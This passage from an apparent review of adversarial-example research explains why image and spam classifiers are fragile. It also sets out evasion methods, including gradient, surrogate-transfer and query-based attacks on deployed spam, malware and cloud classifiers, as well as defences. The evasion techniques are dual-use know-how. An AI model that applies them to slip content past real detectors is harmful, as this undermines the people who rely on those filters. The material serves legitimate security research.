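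Researchers also could not simply build a large RBF network to recognise photographs, because RBF units generalise badly. An image that shifts or rotates soon leaves the neighbourhood of a unit's centre. Goodfellow's group tried several deep models with similar units, and every one that resisted the attack did badly even on its training data.

### Boundaries that lean towards the data

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject the linear explanation. Their first objection is that the shift an attacker can cause in the score w·x grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but so does the score itself, so the ratio between them stays constant, provided that the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, added a little noise, and trained a linear support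 vector machine on each version to tell 3s from 7s. Both machines had 2.7% error. Making each misclassify 99% of its test digits took an l2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

This is correct for enlarged digits, but enlarging an image mostly repeats its pixels. Suppose instead that each of n features varies randomly by about 1 around an average of c in one class and −c in the other. A classifier that adds up the features gives an average input a score of cn, varying randomly by about √n. An attacker has to move every feature by c to bring that input to the boundary. If c stays the same as n grows, the extra dimensions don't help the attacker, as Tanay and Griffin say. But a classifier is right about 99.9% of the time once cn is three times √n, so c can be as small as 3/√n. That is 0.11 for 784 features and 0.008 for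 the 150,528 values of a photograph.

A classifier with high-dimensional inputs can therefore be both accurate and fragile if it combines weak evidence from many features, but high dimension alone doesn't make it fragile.

The second objection is a linear problem without adversarial examples. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine learns to ignore the left half and weigh the right half evenly. An attacker can change its answer only by turning the right half grey and then white or black, which would also change a person's answer. These images have 10,000 pixels, so the example contradicts the claim by Goodfellow's group that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. However, it is an extreme case with the largest possible c, since every pixel in the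 right half identifies the class.

Tanay and Griffin also note that the changes that fool linear digit classifiers look different from those that fool GoogLeNet. The changes to digits are easy to see and resemble an average 3 minus an average 7, while the changes to the photographs GoogLeNet classifies look like fine random noise.

In their own explanation, natural images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. A boundary can cut the sheet in the right place and still be tilted almost parallel to the sheet. Test images lie on the sheet, so nearly all of them get the right label, but a short step off the sheet crosses the boundary.

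They measure the lean as an angle from the boundary of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class whose average image is closer. Suppose the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth of that in another. Increasing the lean towards the low-variance direction from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of inputs, but it can bring the average image about six times closer to the boundary.

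A boundary may lean because this makes the classifier more accurate, or because the classifier has fitted accidents of its training data. Tanay and Griffin produced the second kind of lean by replacing 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise. With a suitable penalty on large weights, the boundary leaned by about 3 degrees. Without the penalty, the classifier fitted every noisy image and its boundary leaned by about 87 degrees. Barely perceptible, noise-like changes then fooled it, much as they fool GoogLeNet. When the task was to tell 3s from 7s, weakening the penalty increased the angle from 4 to 83 degrees, and the test error was lowest at an intermediate angle.

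This shows that a linear classifier can fail in the way that had seemed unique to deep networks. They then suggested that the decision boundaries of deep networks also tilt because of overfitting. They had no direct evidence for this, and later evidence has gone against it.

### Networks are linear only in pieces

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linearity of networks directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A network of ReLU units is exactly linear as long as no unit switches on or off. Their algorithm follows a straight line from one image to another and finds every point where the network passes from one linear piece to the next.

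If the assumption behind the linear explanation held exactly, an image and its attacked version would lie in the same linear piece of the network's function. Researchers who tested this found many pieces between the two. In one set of tests on ordinary networks, the attack direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces as a random direction. Because the pieces could still have had nearly the same slope, the researchers also compared gradients along the way with the gradient at the original image, and found an average difference of more than 250%. They concluded that the assumption was false.

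They probably refuted only its strict form. A gradient has one component for every pixel, and most of these components can change completely without affecting the slope along the line the attacker follows. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) proves that a gradient step fools networks with random weights, and the proof requires the score to be approximately linear only along the direction of that step.

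Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to withstand attacks crossed up to five times fewer pieces than ordinary ones. The safer networks were therefore more linear, which suggests that linearity alone does not make a network vulnerable. The shift ε‖w‖₁ depends on how steep a linear function is, and a linear function can be nearly flat.

The linear approximation works well for very small changes. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) used it to predict how large a change each MNIST test digit would need, and the predictions were most accurate for the digits that needed the smallest changes. They also found that the number of extra errors an attack caused rose roughly in proportion to ε in linear models, small networks and the best image networks of the time, with exponents between 0.9 and 1.3 for the usual attacks. The same was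 true of a network trained on digits with randomly shuffled labels.

Their explanation is that in every model, some inputs have almost equal scores for their two likeliest classes, and a slightly larger ε changes the prediction for slightly more of them. The models do share this pattern, but almost any smooth score would produce it. It doesn't explain why such a small change causes errors on so many images. For the large image networks, an ε of 0.2 grey levels, on a scale from 0 to 255, added errors on 10% to 25% of test images.

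### Useful features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found that a network can learn something true from the changes that make an example adversarial. This would not be possible if overfitting caused adversarial examples, because the changes would then be meaningless accidents.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

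E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each input:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature that is useful but not robust helps a classifier on ordinary images but misleads it on attacked ones. The sum of many weakly informative pixels in the example above is one such feature.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10:

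1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Alter the image very slightly, until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat" and put it in a new training set.
4. Train a new network on that set alone, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

To a person, the pictures in the new training set look wrongly labelled. When the labels were chosen at random, the new network still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by chance. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible content would misclassify the test images. The new network still classified 43.7% of them correctly. The tiny changes must therefore have contained information that networks use to recognise real cats.

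In the random version, a little of the visible content could have helped, because the alterations may strengthen it slightly. In the harder version, the visible content could only have hurt, so 43.7% is the more convincing figure.

Ilyas and colleagues also use this to explain transfer, arguing that different networks learn the same useful features because those features are in the data. Of five network designs, those that learned most from the altered images were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network.

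All of this can happen in linear models too. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes that follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier for them is linear, with weights Σ⁻¹μ. Suppose that one feature averages ±1 with a standard deviation of 1, and a second, independent feature averages ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first feature alone gives 84% accuracy, and the average input of each class is 1 unit from the boundary. The formula gives the two features weights of 1 and 40. Using both raises accuracy to almost 99%, but the average input of each class is then only 0.125 units from the boundary.

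This boundary leans by 83 degrees in Tanay and Griffin's sense because leaning helps it classify the data. The two accounts therefore describe much the same geometry but disagree about what produces it. For ordinary deep networks, the relabelling experiment favours the data over overfitting as the explanation. The formula for the weights is far older than deep learning, so researchers could have worked out the linear case long before deep networks.

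The features account doesn't explain every failure. Ilyas and colleagues mention that another researcher constructed adversarial examples from which a network cannot learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights. It separates these bugs, which the data alone would not explain, from attacks that exploit fragile features.

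### What theorems prove about random networks

Since about 2020, mathematicians have proved that networks can be fragile without being trained on any data. The networks they study have random weights, so an "error" means only that a small change to the input flips the answer. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) starts with a linear score with random weights. Its positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, so w·x is tiny compared with ‖w‖ times ‖x‖, and a small step along the gradient can reverse its sign. Tanay and Griffin's condition fails here because the score no longer grows in proportion to the dimension. The paper then proves that random ReLU networks of fixed depth are almost linear over a large enough region for the same step to work. Extremely deep random networks are an exception, since their output hardly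 depends on the input.

Montanari and Wu removed the limits on layer width. Daniely and Mehalel extended the result to convolutional networks in February 2026. A 2025 proof had covered convolutional networks but required larger changes and gave no method for finding them.

The outline of the 2026 proof is short. With high probability, the network's output at x is at most some constant a, and its gradient there has a length of at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3. Following the gradient over that distance therefore moves the output by at least:

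(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3

This is more than a, so the answer flips. The constants a and C don't grow with the number of inputs, but the length of a typical image does, so the step gets smaller relative to the image as images get larger. This is essentially the linear argument with a guarantee that the network doesn't curve too much.

The changes that fooled AlexNet were roughly 1% of the length of an ordinary photograph, with both measured as vectors of pixel values. That is about four times the change that typically flips the output of a random linear classifier with as many inputs. So AlexNet wasn't unusually easy to fool by the standard of linear classifiers. Its failures surprised people because they were comparing it with human vision.

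Theorems about trained networks are much weaker. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether training preserves the nearly linear behaviour. Montanari and Wu mention a proof that certain trained two-layer networks are fragile, but it assumes that the number of training examples is at most the square root of the number of network inputs. For MNIST, that would allow at most 28 training images, whereas the usual training set has 60,000.

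### Features that share directions

Work from 2025 and 2026 looks for the cause in how a trained network stores what it has learned. A layer with 500 units can represent thousands of features if each is a direction in the space of the units' values and only a few are active at once. The directions cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Researchers call this superposition. If feature i has direction vᵢ and strength aᵢ, and each direction has length 1, then reading off feature j gives:

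aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over the other features i

The sum is small on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make it large by slightly activating many unrelated features, each in the direction that increases it. This is the 2014 argument applied to features inside the network instead of pixels.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether such interference makes networks vulnerable, using small artificial networks that had to represent many classes in a narrow layer. Attacks found by gradient search closely matched those calculated from the directions that represented the features, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. When features varied independently, each network arranged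 its directions differently and 5% of attacks transferred between networks, compared with 98% when strong correlations forced every network into the same arrangement.

The basic version of these networks has no nonlinear units, so it is a linear classifier, and researchers in 2005 would have recognized the formula for attacking it. The account of which directions training produces is new.

How much this explains in realistic networks is less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches, on CIFAR-10. They predicted how an attack that turns one class into another would affect the scores of the remaining classes. With only two dimensions for ten classes, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of ordinary images correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation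 fell to 0.16. They claim that superposition is sufficient for fragility, not that it is necessary, and these results don't support a much stronger claim.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks, they found that more superposition made a network more fragile and that training on attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they could test only the effect of training on attacks, and had to estimate superposition indirectly. They also write that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects their result with the work of Ilyas and colleagues, arguing that training on attacks makes a network abandon its fragile features, which leaves fewer features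 to pack into the same space. In an artificial dataset where Elimadi knew which features were fragile, the network dropped exactly those.

Researchers still disagree about where fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to the data and the kind of change an attacker may make. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features share its direction. Comparing networks that learn the same features but have different amounts of room to represent them would help distinguish these explanations, but so far researchers have done this convincingly only in small models.

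### The shared arithmetic and the learned directions

In both linear classifiers and deep networks, many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in the score. Close to a given input, a deep network's score behaves enough like a weighted sum for this to happen, and its gradient shows which way to make the changes. Classical theory could have predicted this. Someone who trained a linear classifier on pixels in 2005 and limited the change per pixel, instead of the number of pixels changed, would have quickly found adversarial examples.

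Linear models and deep networks are fragile for somewhat different reasons. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with a hidden layer and enough units can keep its output constant around each training example while still giving different outputs for different examples, which a linear model cannot do. A linear classifier is therefore limited by what it can express, while a deep network could in principle be robust, but ordinary training doesn't make it so.

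The directions in which a network is sensitive also depend on what it has learned. For a linear classifier and simple data, one can calculate these directions in advance from the averages and spreads of the classes, but nobody can yet do this for an ordinary image network. The idea that all networks resemble one linear classifier is reasonable for MNIST, where a linear classifier does well, but it cannot be right for photographs, because Karpathy's best linear model recognised only 3% of them. Networks that recognise photographs and share their mistakes must have learned similar features that no linear function of the pixels captures, and the theory of 2013 could not predict what those features would be.

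## Which attack methods carried over to deep networks

An attacker doesn't have to predict what a network will learn, because the attacker can compute its gradient once it has been trained. Most of the attacks that made deep networks look fragile had forerunners in research on spam and malware. Some later researchers knowingly built on this work, but several seem to have reached the same methods independently.

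### Iterative gradient attacks

The 2013 attack on PDF detectors took many small steps against the gradient and returned to the permitted region whenever a step left it. If Π stands for that return, or projection, each step is:

x ← Π(x − t∇F(x)/‖∇F(x)‖)

Here F is the objective the attacker wants to lower, and t is the step length. Dividing by the gradient's length makes every step equally long, however steep the objective is.

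In July 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, attacked Inception v3, an image network from Google. They took the fast gradient sign method, which makes one large step, and repeated it with small ones:

x ← Clip(x + α sign(∇J(x, y)))

J is the training loss for the correct label y, and α is one grey level. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, Clip moves it back to that limit. A year later, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used almost the same step but began from a random point in the permitted region.

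| | Biggio and colleagues | Kurakin and colleagues | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Lower the score, with or without the mimicry term | Raise the loss for the correct label | Raise the loss for the correct label |
| Limit in the main tests | l1 | l-infinity | l-infinity |
| Step | Fixed length along the gradient, or one keyword at a time | One grey level for every pixel | 0.01 of the range for digits, 2 grey levels for colour photographs |
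| Start | The original input | The original input | A random point near the original, up to 20 times |
| End | When the objective stops falling | After a set number of steps, 20 for ε = 16 | After a set number of steps, from 7 to 100 |

These methods are more similar than they appear in the table. Clipping is a form of projection, because moving each pixel that exceeds its limit back to that limit gives the nearest permitted image under an l-infinity constraint. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives the steps for l1, l2 and l-infinity from the same linear approximation, and the choice of norm determines the direction of the step. The attack that added one keyword at a time to a PDF was therefore the l1 version of the attack that later researchers ran on image networks.

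Kurakin and colleagues compared single-step and repeated-step attacks on 50,000 photographs. A single step halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest limits on how much each pixel could change (ε). Raising the limit then made little difference until ε reached 32 grey levels, and beyond that the picture became hard to recognise. Many small steps did more damage at limits below 48 grey levels and left the content of the picture intact.

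Mądry and colleagues used random starts to test whether a gradient search comes close to the worst permitted change. For a few images, they started the search from 100,000 random points around each. The searches ended far apart but with very similar losses, and the group conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. More searching still helped the attacker somewhat. The group's hardened digit classifier was 95.6% accurate against a single step, 93.2% against 40 steps from one start, and 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 starts.

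None of these papers introduced projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues describe as the standard method for large optimisation problems with constraints. The 2013 paper was first only in using it to evade nonlinear classifiers. Kurakin and colleagues cite that paper in their introduction, but they present their own method as an extension of the fast gradient sign method, and Mądry and colleagues credit them for it. It seems fair to say that the update was reinvented. The evidence about random starts was new, since the 2013 study had always started from the original file.

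### Surrogates and transfer

The attacker of 2013 trained a surrogate of the same type as the target on 100 files that the target had labelled. Biggio and colleagues suggested that an attacker could choose the files more cleverly, and pointed to the query methods that Lowd and Meek had developed for spam filters. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, did choose more cleverly, though with a different method:

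1. Collect 100 images of digits and ask the target to label them.
2. Train a surrogate on these labels.
3. Move each image a small step in a direction to which the surrogate is sensitive, and ask the target to label the new images.
4. Add them to the training set and train the surrogate again.

The training set doubles in each round, so three rounds take 800 labels and six take 6,400. A refined version adds only a random selection of new images in the later rounds and takes 2,000 labels for six rounds.

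They tried this on two commercial services, from Amazon and Google, that trained a classifier on whatever data a customer uploaded and did not let the customer choose the type of model. The researchers uploaded the MNIST digits, and both services produced classifiers that were about 92% accurate. The table gives the share of altered digits that each service then misclassified, when the attack could change every pixel by 0.3 of the full range:

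| Surrogate | Labels requested | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 800 | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| Deep network, refined version | 2,000 | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| Logistic regression, refined version | 2,000 | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| Deep network | 6,400 | 96.78% | 97.17% |
| Logistic regression | 6,400 | 96.43% | 92.05% |

Papernot and colleagues later found a page in Amazon's documentation that identified the model as logistic regression. The attack had worked against a linear classifier, the same kind of model as Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter. With only 800 labels, the model misclassified examples made with the linear surrogate more often than those made with the deep one. Google never disclosed its method, but Papernot's team suspected that it was also shallow. These results show how little an attacker needs to know, but they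 are weak evidence about deep networks. The same group had earlier used a deep surrogate to attack a deep network hosted by MetaMind.

The wider comparison, also on MNIST, covered deep networks, logistic regression, linear support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give an input the class of the most similar training example. When the researchers altered digits to fool logistic regression, a support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of them and a decision tree 87.42%. A vote among all five models still got 44.14% wrong. The decision tree was the easiest to fool, with error rates from 47.20% to 89.29% depending on which model the digits had been altered to fool, and the deep network was the hardest, at 0.82% to 38.27%.

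The lower ends of these ranges need some caution. The attack on the tree changed each pixel by only about 1% of its range on average, compared with 11.5% for the other attacks, so other models were less likely to misclassify the digits it altered. But the results are clear enough to show that attacks transferred easily between quite different classical models, and that the deep network was not the most vulnerable model.

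Papernot and colleagues reinvented the surrogate model and extended its use. They cite the 2013 paper for its attack on support vector machines, yet write that earlier work assumed knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters. In that paper's PDF experiments, the attacker with a surrogate knew the type of model but not its parameters. Papernot's group also showed that attacks transfer across five kinds of model, which went well beyond anything in the 2013 paper and beyond the few pairs of models that Szegedy's group had compared.

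### Why an attack on one model works on another

Demontis and colleagues, a group of eight that includes Biggio and Roli, took up the question that these experiments had left open. Suppose that the attacker moves an input by a distance ε along the gradient of the surrogate's loss. If the target's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by about:

ε‖∇ℓ‖ cos θ

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the target's loss and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. An attacker with full knowledge of the target can raise its loss by about ε‖∇ℓ‖, and one with a surrogate can raise it by cos θ times that amount. A random direction in the space of 28-by-28 images typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with any given gradient. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.3 is a poor copy of the target, but following its gradient still raises the loss about eight times as much as a typical random step of the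 same size.

The formula contains two of the three factors they identify: how steep the target's loss is and how well its gradient aligns with the surrogate's. The third is how much the surrogate's loss would change if the attacker trained the surrogate on a different sample of the same data. A complicated surrogate may have a jagged loss, so the attacker's search can end at a point that fools only that surrogate.

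They tested these ideas on models that told 8s from 9s. They trained the target on 5,900 digits and the surrogate on a different 5,900, without asking the target for any labels. They trained a simple and a complex version of each kind of model by varying settings such as the penalty on large weights. Within each kind of model that they could attack by gradient, the simple version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under attack. Simple models also tended to make better surrogates, which fits the success of logistic regression against Amazon. Gradient sizes can be compared only within one kind of model, because a support vector machine with a larger gradient than a network is not necessarily easier to fool.

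In this case, researchers knowingly extended the older work to deep networks. For two linear classifiers, the formula is exact and θ is the angle between their weight vectors, so spam researchers could have written it down in 2005. Mądry and colleagues had meanwhile seen the same relation in image networks. As they made their networks larger, the gradients of separate networks became less correlated and attacks transferred less well between them.

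### Searching with yes-or-no answers

An attacker can also do without a surrogate and work directly from the target's verdicts. Lowd and Meek turned this into a precise problem in *Adversarial Learning*. The attacker has an ideal message xᵃ, the best possible sales pitch, which the filter blocks. A different message x costs the attacker:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

The number aᵢ is the penalty for changing feature i by one unit. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can submit others to see whether they pass. The attacker must find a message that passes with close to the lowest possible total penalty, using a number of queries that grows no faster than a power of the number of features.

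For a linear classifier whose features can take any value, the solution is a series of searches along straight lines:

1. Find where the verdict flips between the two messages, as in the good word attack. The last feature changed must have a non-zero weight.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the message is almost exactly on the boundary, then move it a known distance away.
3. For every other feature, find how far it has to move to flip the verdict. If one feature has to move by 0.5 and another by 2, the first has four times the weight.
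4. Go back to xᵃ and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, until the message passes.

Changing a single feature is enough because changing any other feature would lower the score by less for the same cost. Lowd and Meek prove that the attacker can get within any chosen margin of the lowest cost, such as 1%, and that a smaller margin requires few extra queries.

Words are harder because each one is either present or absent. Even deciding whether a word can affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Lowd and Meek avoid this problem by starting from a message that already passes. The attacker undoes its changes from the intended message one at a time, or replaces two changes with one, as long as the message still passes. They prove that if all changes count equally, then once neither step is possible, the message has at most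 twice the minimum number of changes.

In tests with 23,000 dictionary words, the median cost was 14% above the minimum for naive Bayes and 17% above it for maximum entropy, and the cost was never more than 50% above the minimum. But the median attack took 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. The attacker never found a first useful word in 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy.

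Nelson and colleagues later proved a similar guarantee for classifiers in which one of the two classes is a convex region, as Han and Rubinstein (2017) recount in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*. Deep networks do not have this property.

Decision-based attacks on deep networks, which also use only the label the network chooses, address almost the same problem for pictures. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2017, starts from a picture that the network already gets wrong and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping only the steps that leave the answer wrong. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2019, finds the boundary between the two pictures by repeated halving, as Lowd and Meek did between two messages. Ten queries locate the point where the label changes to within a thousandth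 of the distance between the pictures. The attack then tries small random changes around that point to estimate which way the boundary faces.

Adding random changes was sensible because measuring every feature separately, at ten queries each, would take about 1.5 million queries for a photograph with 150,528 values. But the attacker no longer knows how close the result is to the best possible one. A linear boundary has the same orientation everywhere, so the attacker can measure it in one place and use that measurement elsewhere. A network's boundary can bend, so a much nearer crossing may lie in a direction the attacker never tried. The problem and the search for the boundary were more than ten years old by 2017. The guarantee for linear classifiers did not carry over, and nobody has found an equally strong one for ordinary deep networks.

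### Flat gradients

When the 2013 attack followed only the classifier's score, the neural networks seemed "much more robust" than the support vector machines. Biggio and colleagues did not take this as a sign of security, because a network's score, they explained, can be almost flat far from the threshold. The search therefore stopped after a few steps for most malicious files and could not begin for many of them.

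One reason is that the gradient contains the factor g(1 − g), which is almost zero when the network is very confident. The attacker could instead follow the gradient of the weighted sum before the final sigmoid, but the hidden units are also sigmoids and may have flat regions too.

The mimicry term, which pulls the file towards legitimate examples, restarted the stalled attack, and many more malicious files evaded detection. With the paper's settings, a single legitimate file ten keywords away could contribute about 3.7 to this term, while the network's output never exceeds 1. So in the flat regions, the attack mostly copied legitimate files and made little use of the network.

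Researchers now call this situation gradient masking, meaning that the gradients are useless to an attacker but the model can still be fooled in some other way. The 2013 paper correctly diagnosed an early case and offered a remedy. Even so, designers of defences for deep networks mistook flat gradients for security several times in the following years.

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and others proposed in 2015, is the best-known example. It trains a network to reproduce the probabilities of another network, and divides the scores by a "temperature" T before turning them into probabilities:

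pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

With T at 100 during training, the network has to learn very large scores zᵢ to give a confident answer. When T is set back to 1 for use, a lead that counted as 5 in training counts as 500, so the other classes get a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss also rounds to zero. But dividing all the scores by the same number never changes which one is highest, so the boundaries between classes stay where they were.

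Carlini and Wagner broke the defence by working directly with the scores zᵢ. An attacker can also use a surrogate with a smoother score, which Biggio and Roli regard as a return of their 2013 idea. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven depended on gradients being in some way useless to the attacker. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

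The same mistake is possible with kernel machines. The parameter γ in an RBF kernel sets how fast similarity falls with distance. For the closest pair of different digits in Goodfellow's comparison, the similarity is 0.67 if γ is 0.05, but only 0.02 if γ is 0.5. Han and Rubinstein trained support vector machines on MNIST with both settings. Gradient descent fooled the machine with the smaller γ about 92% of the time and the one with the larger γ about 24% of the time. The machine with the larger γ was also more accurate on ordinary digits, at 94.8% compared with 87%, so it looked better on both measures.

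They then changed the objective, because lowering the leading class's score may also lower the runner-up's and leave their order unchanged. Their new attack lowers the ratio of the leader's score to the runner-up's, and it fooled the second machine on every digit they tried. The ratio is less useful when the runner-up's score is negative, so the attack succeeded on only 71.2% of another collection of digits, compared with 38.2% for gradient descent.

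Han and Rubinstein nevertheless recommend a suitable γ as protection against gradient descent. It does protect against gradient descent on the score, but an attacker doesn't have to use that method. Han and Rubinstein could not test the ratio on two-class classifiers, so the narrow kernel may have given some real protection there.

Masking also limits what one can conclude from random starts. If a network's gradients are zero, every search ends near its starting point, and the losses may well be similar for that reason alone. Attacks built on another model are a better check because they don't use the target's gradients. If they succeed more often than direct attacks, something is wrong with the direct ones. The hardened digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues passes this check, with 89.3% accuracy under the strongest direct attack and 95.7% under an attack built on a separately trained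 copy.

### Attacks that travelled back to classical models

Biggio and colleagues left decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers to future work. By the time others studied them, the findings about deep networks were well known, and researchers had begun to apply ideas from work on deep networks to other classifiers.

Like Szegedy's group, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph searched for the nearest error in their 2015 attack on sets of decision trees. They represented each yes-or-no test in the trees as a variable that must be 0 or 1. The test results must lead to exactly one end point in every tree, and the values at those end points must add up to the wrong verdict. If a solver runs to completion, no error is closer than the one it finds. Gradient attacks on networks give only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, so researchers could measure that distance more exactly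 for trees than for deep networks.

Papernot and colleagues say they built on attacks against deep networks. To attack a single decision tree, they find a nearby leaf with a different class and change the features tested on the way to it. Earlier attacks on trees existed, although Papernot and colleagues believed theirs was the first of its kind. Šrndić and Laskov had evaded a tree in much the same way in 2013, by adding a path to a PDF, and Kantchelian's team had already solved the harder problem of evading many trees together.

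Their method for linear support vector machines moves the input straight towards the boundary, and they recommend it as needing less computation than the 2013 attack because it requires no optimisation. On a linear classifier, however, the steps of the 2013 attack already amount to one long step, at least until some feature reaches its limit. For nearest neighbours, they replaced the single closest example with a weighted average in which an example at distance d has weight exp(−d²), which gives the classifier a gradient. The weighted average also resembles the 2013 paper's suggestion to guide the search with something like the mimicry term.

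Attacks that aim for one particular wrong class also carried over to deep networks. Han and Rubinstein tried to make an RBF machine misclassify each digit as each of the other nine. They seldom got it to classify a digit as "0", because its score for that class was always negative. Their success rate doubled when they first turned the digit into a "6".

### What had no classical precedent

Universal perturbations seem to be the most clearly new attack method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adding a single pattern to photographs can make a network misclassify most of them, and that the same pattern also works on other networks. An attacker can calculate such a pattern once and use it on pictures taken later.

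Spammers had a similar attack, though. Adding δ to any input of a linear classifier shifts its score by the same amount, w·δ, so every attack on a linear classifier is universal. Lowd and Meek's lists of good words worked this way, since the same words got half of all the blocked spam through. The new finding, which the linear theory did not imply, was that a deep network also has directions that work for most photographs, even though its gradient differs from one photograph to the next.

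Physical attacks are more plausibly new. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in ordinary indoor light, and gave the new photographs to the network. A large fraction still fooled it, even though they had not adjusted the alterations for the printer or the camera. Spam and malware reach a classifier as files, so spammers and malware writers control every character, and researchers had no reason to ask whether a calculated change would survive printing and photographing.

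## Which defences carried over to deep networks

The standard defence for image networks is adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked versions of its own training images. Dalvi and colleagues described the basic idea in 2004, in one of the first papers on evasion. They calculated how a spammer would respond to a given filter, then built a filter that allowed for that response. The calculation was manageable because the filter was linear, and most of the defences that researchers devised over the following decade also depended on linearity.

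### A filter that allows for the spammer's response

The spammer and the filter's owner know each other's gains and losses. In the experiments, the spammer gains 20 units for every spam message that gets through and loses one unit for every word added, so adding more than 20 words to a message produces a net loss. The filter's owner gains one unit for every correct decision, loses one for every spam message that gets through, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for every legitimate message blocked.

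The filter is naive Bayes, so each word adds to or subtracts from the score. If a spam message scores above the threshold, the spammer looks for the set of changes that takes the least effort and brings the score down to the threshold or below. When every word takes the same effort to add, the spammer starts with the words that lower the score most. When longer words take more effort, the spammer faces a form of the knapsack problem, for which nobody knows an efficient exact method. Dalvi and colleagues rounded the scores to whole steps so that a computer could build the solution from solutions to smaller versions of the problem.

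The filter's owner can run the same calculation. Legitimate senders don't disguise their mail, so the owner has to revise only one estimate, the probability that a spam message arrives in the form x′:

P′(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every message x that the spammer would send as x′

Suppose a message has a probability of 0.001 in legitimate mail and 0.0001 in spam, the two kinds of mail are equally common, and both errors are equally bad. Naive Bayes lets the message through. Now suppose two other spam messages, with probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001, would both take this form after the easiest disguise. The new filter adds their probabilities to the message's probability in spam, which rises to 0.0031, and blocks the message. The same reasoning lets through some legitimate mail that naive Bayes would block. A message that looks like undisguised spam is probably legitimate if a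 spammer could easily have disguised it.

One of the two test collections held 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. These are the results when blocking a legitimate message cost 10 units:

| Spammer's method | Spam that naive Bayes missed | Spam that the new filter missed |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | – |
| Adding words, at equal cost | 481 | 93 |
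| Adding words, at a cost per letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words got every spam message past naive Bayes, but the new filter missed no more spam under this attack than naive Bayes had missed without it. The new filter also blocked no legitimate messages in the two tests with added words, while naive Bayes blocked two.

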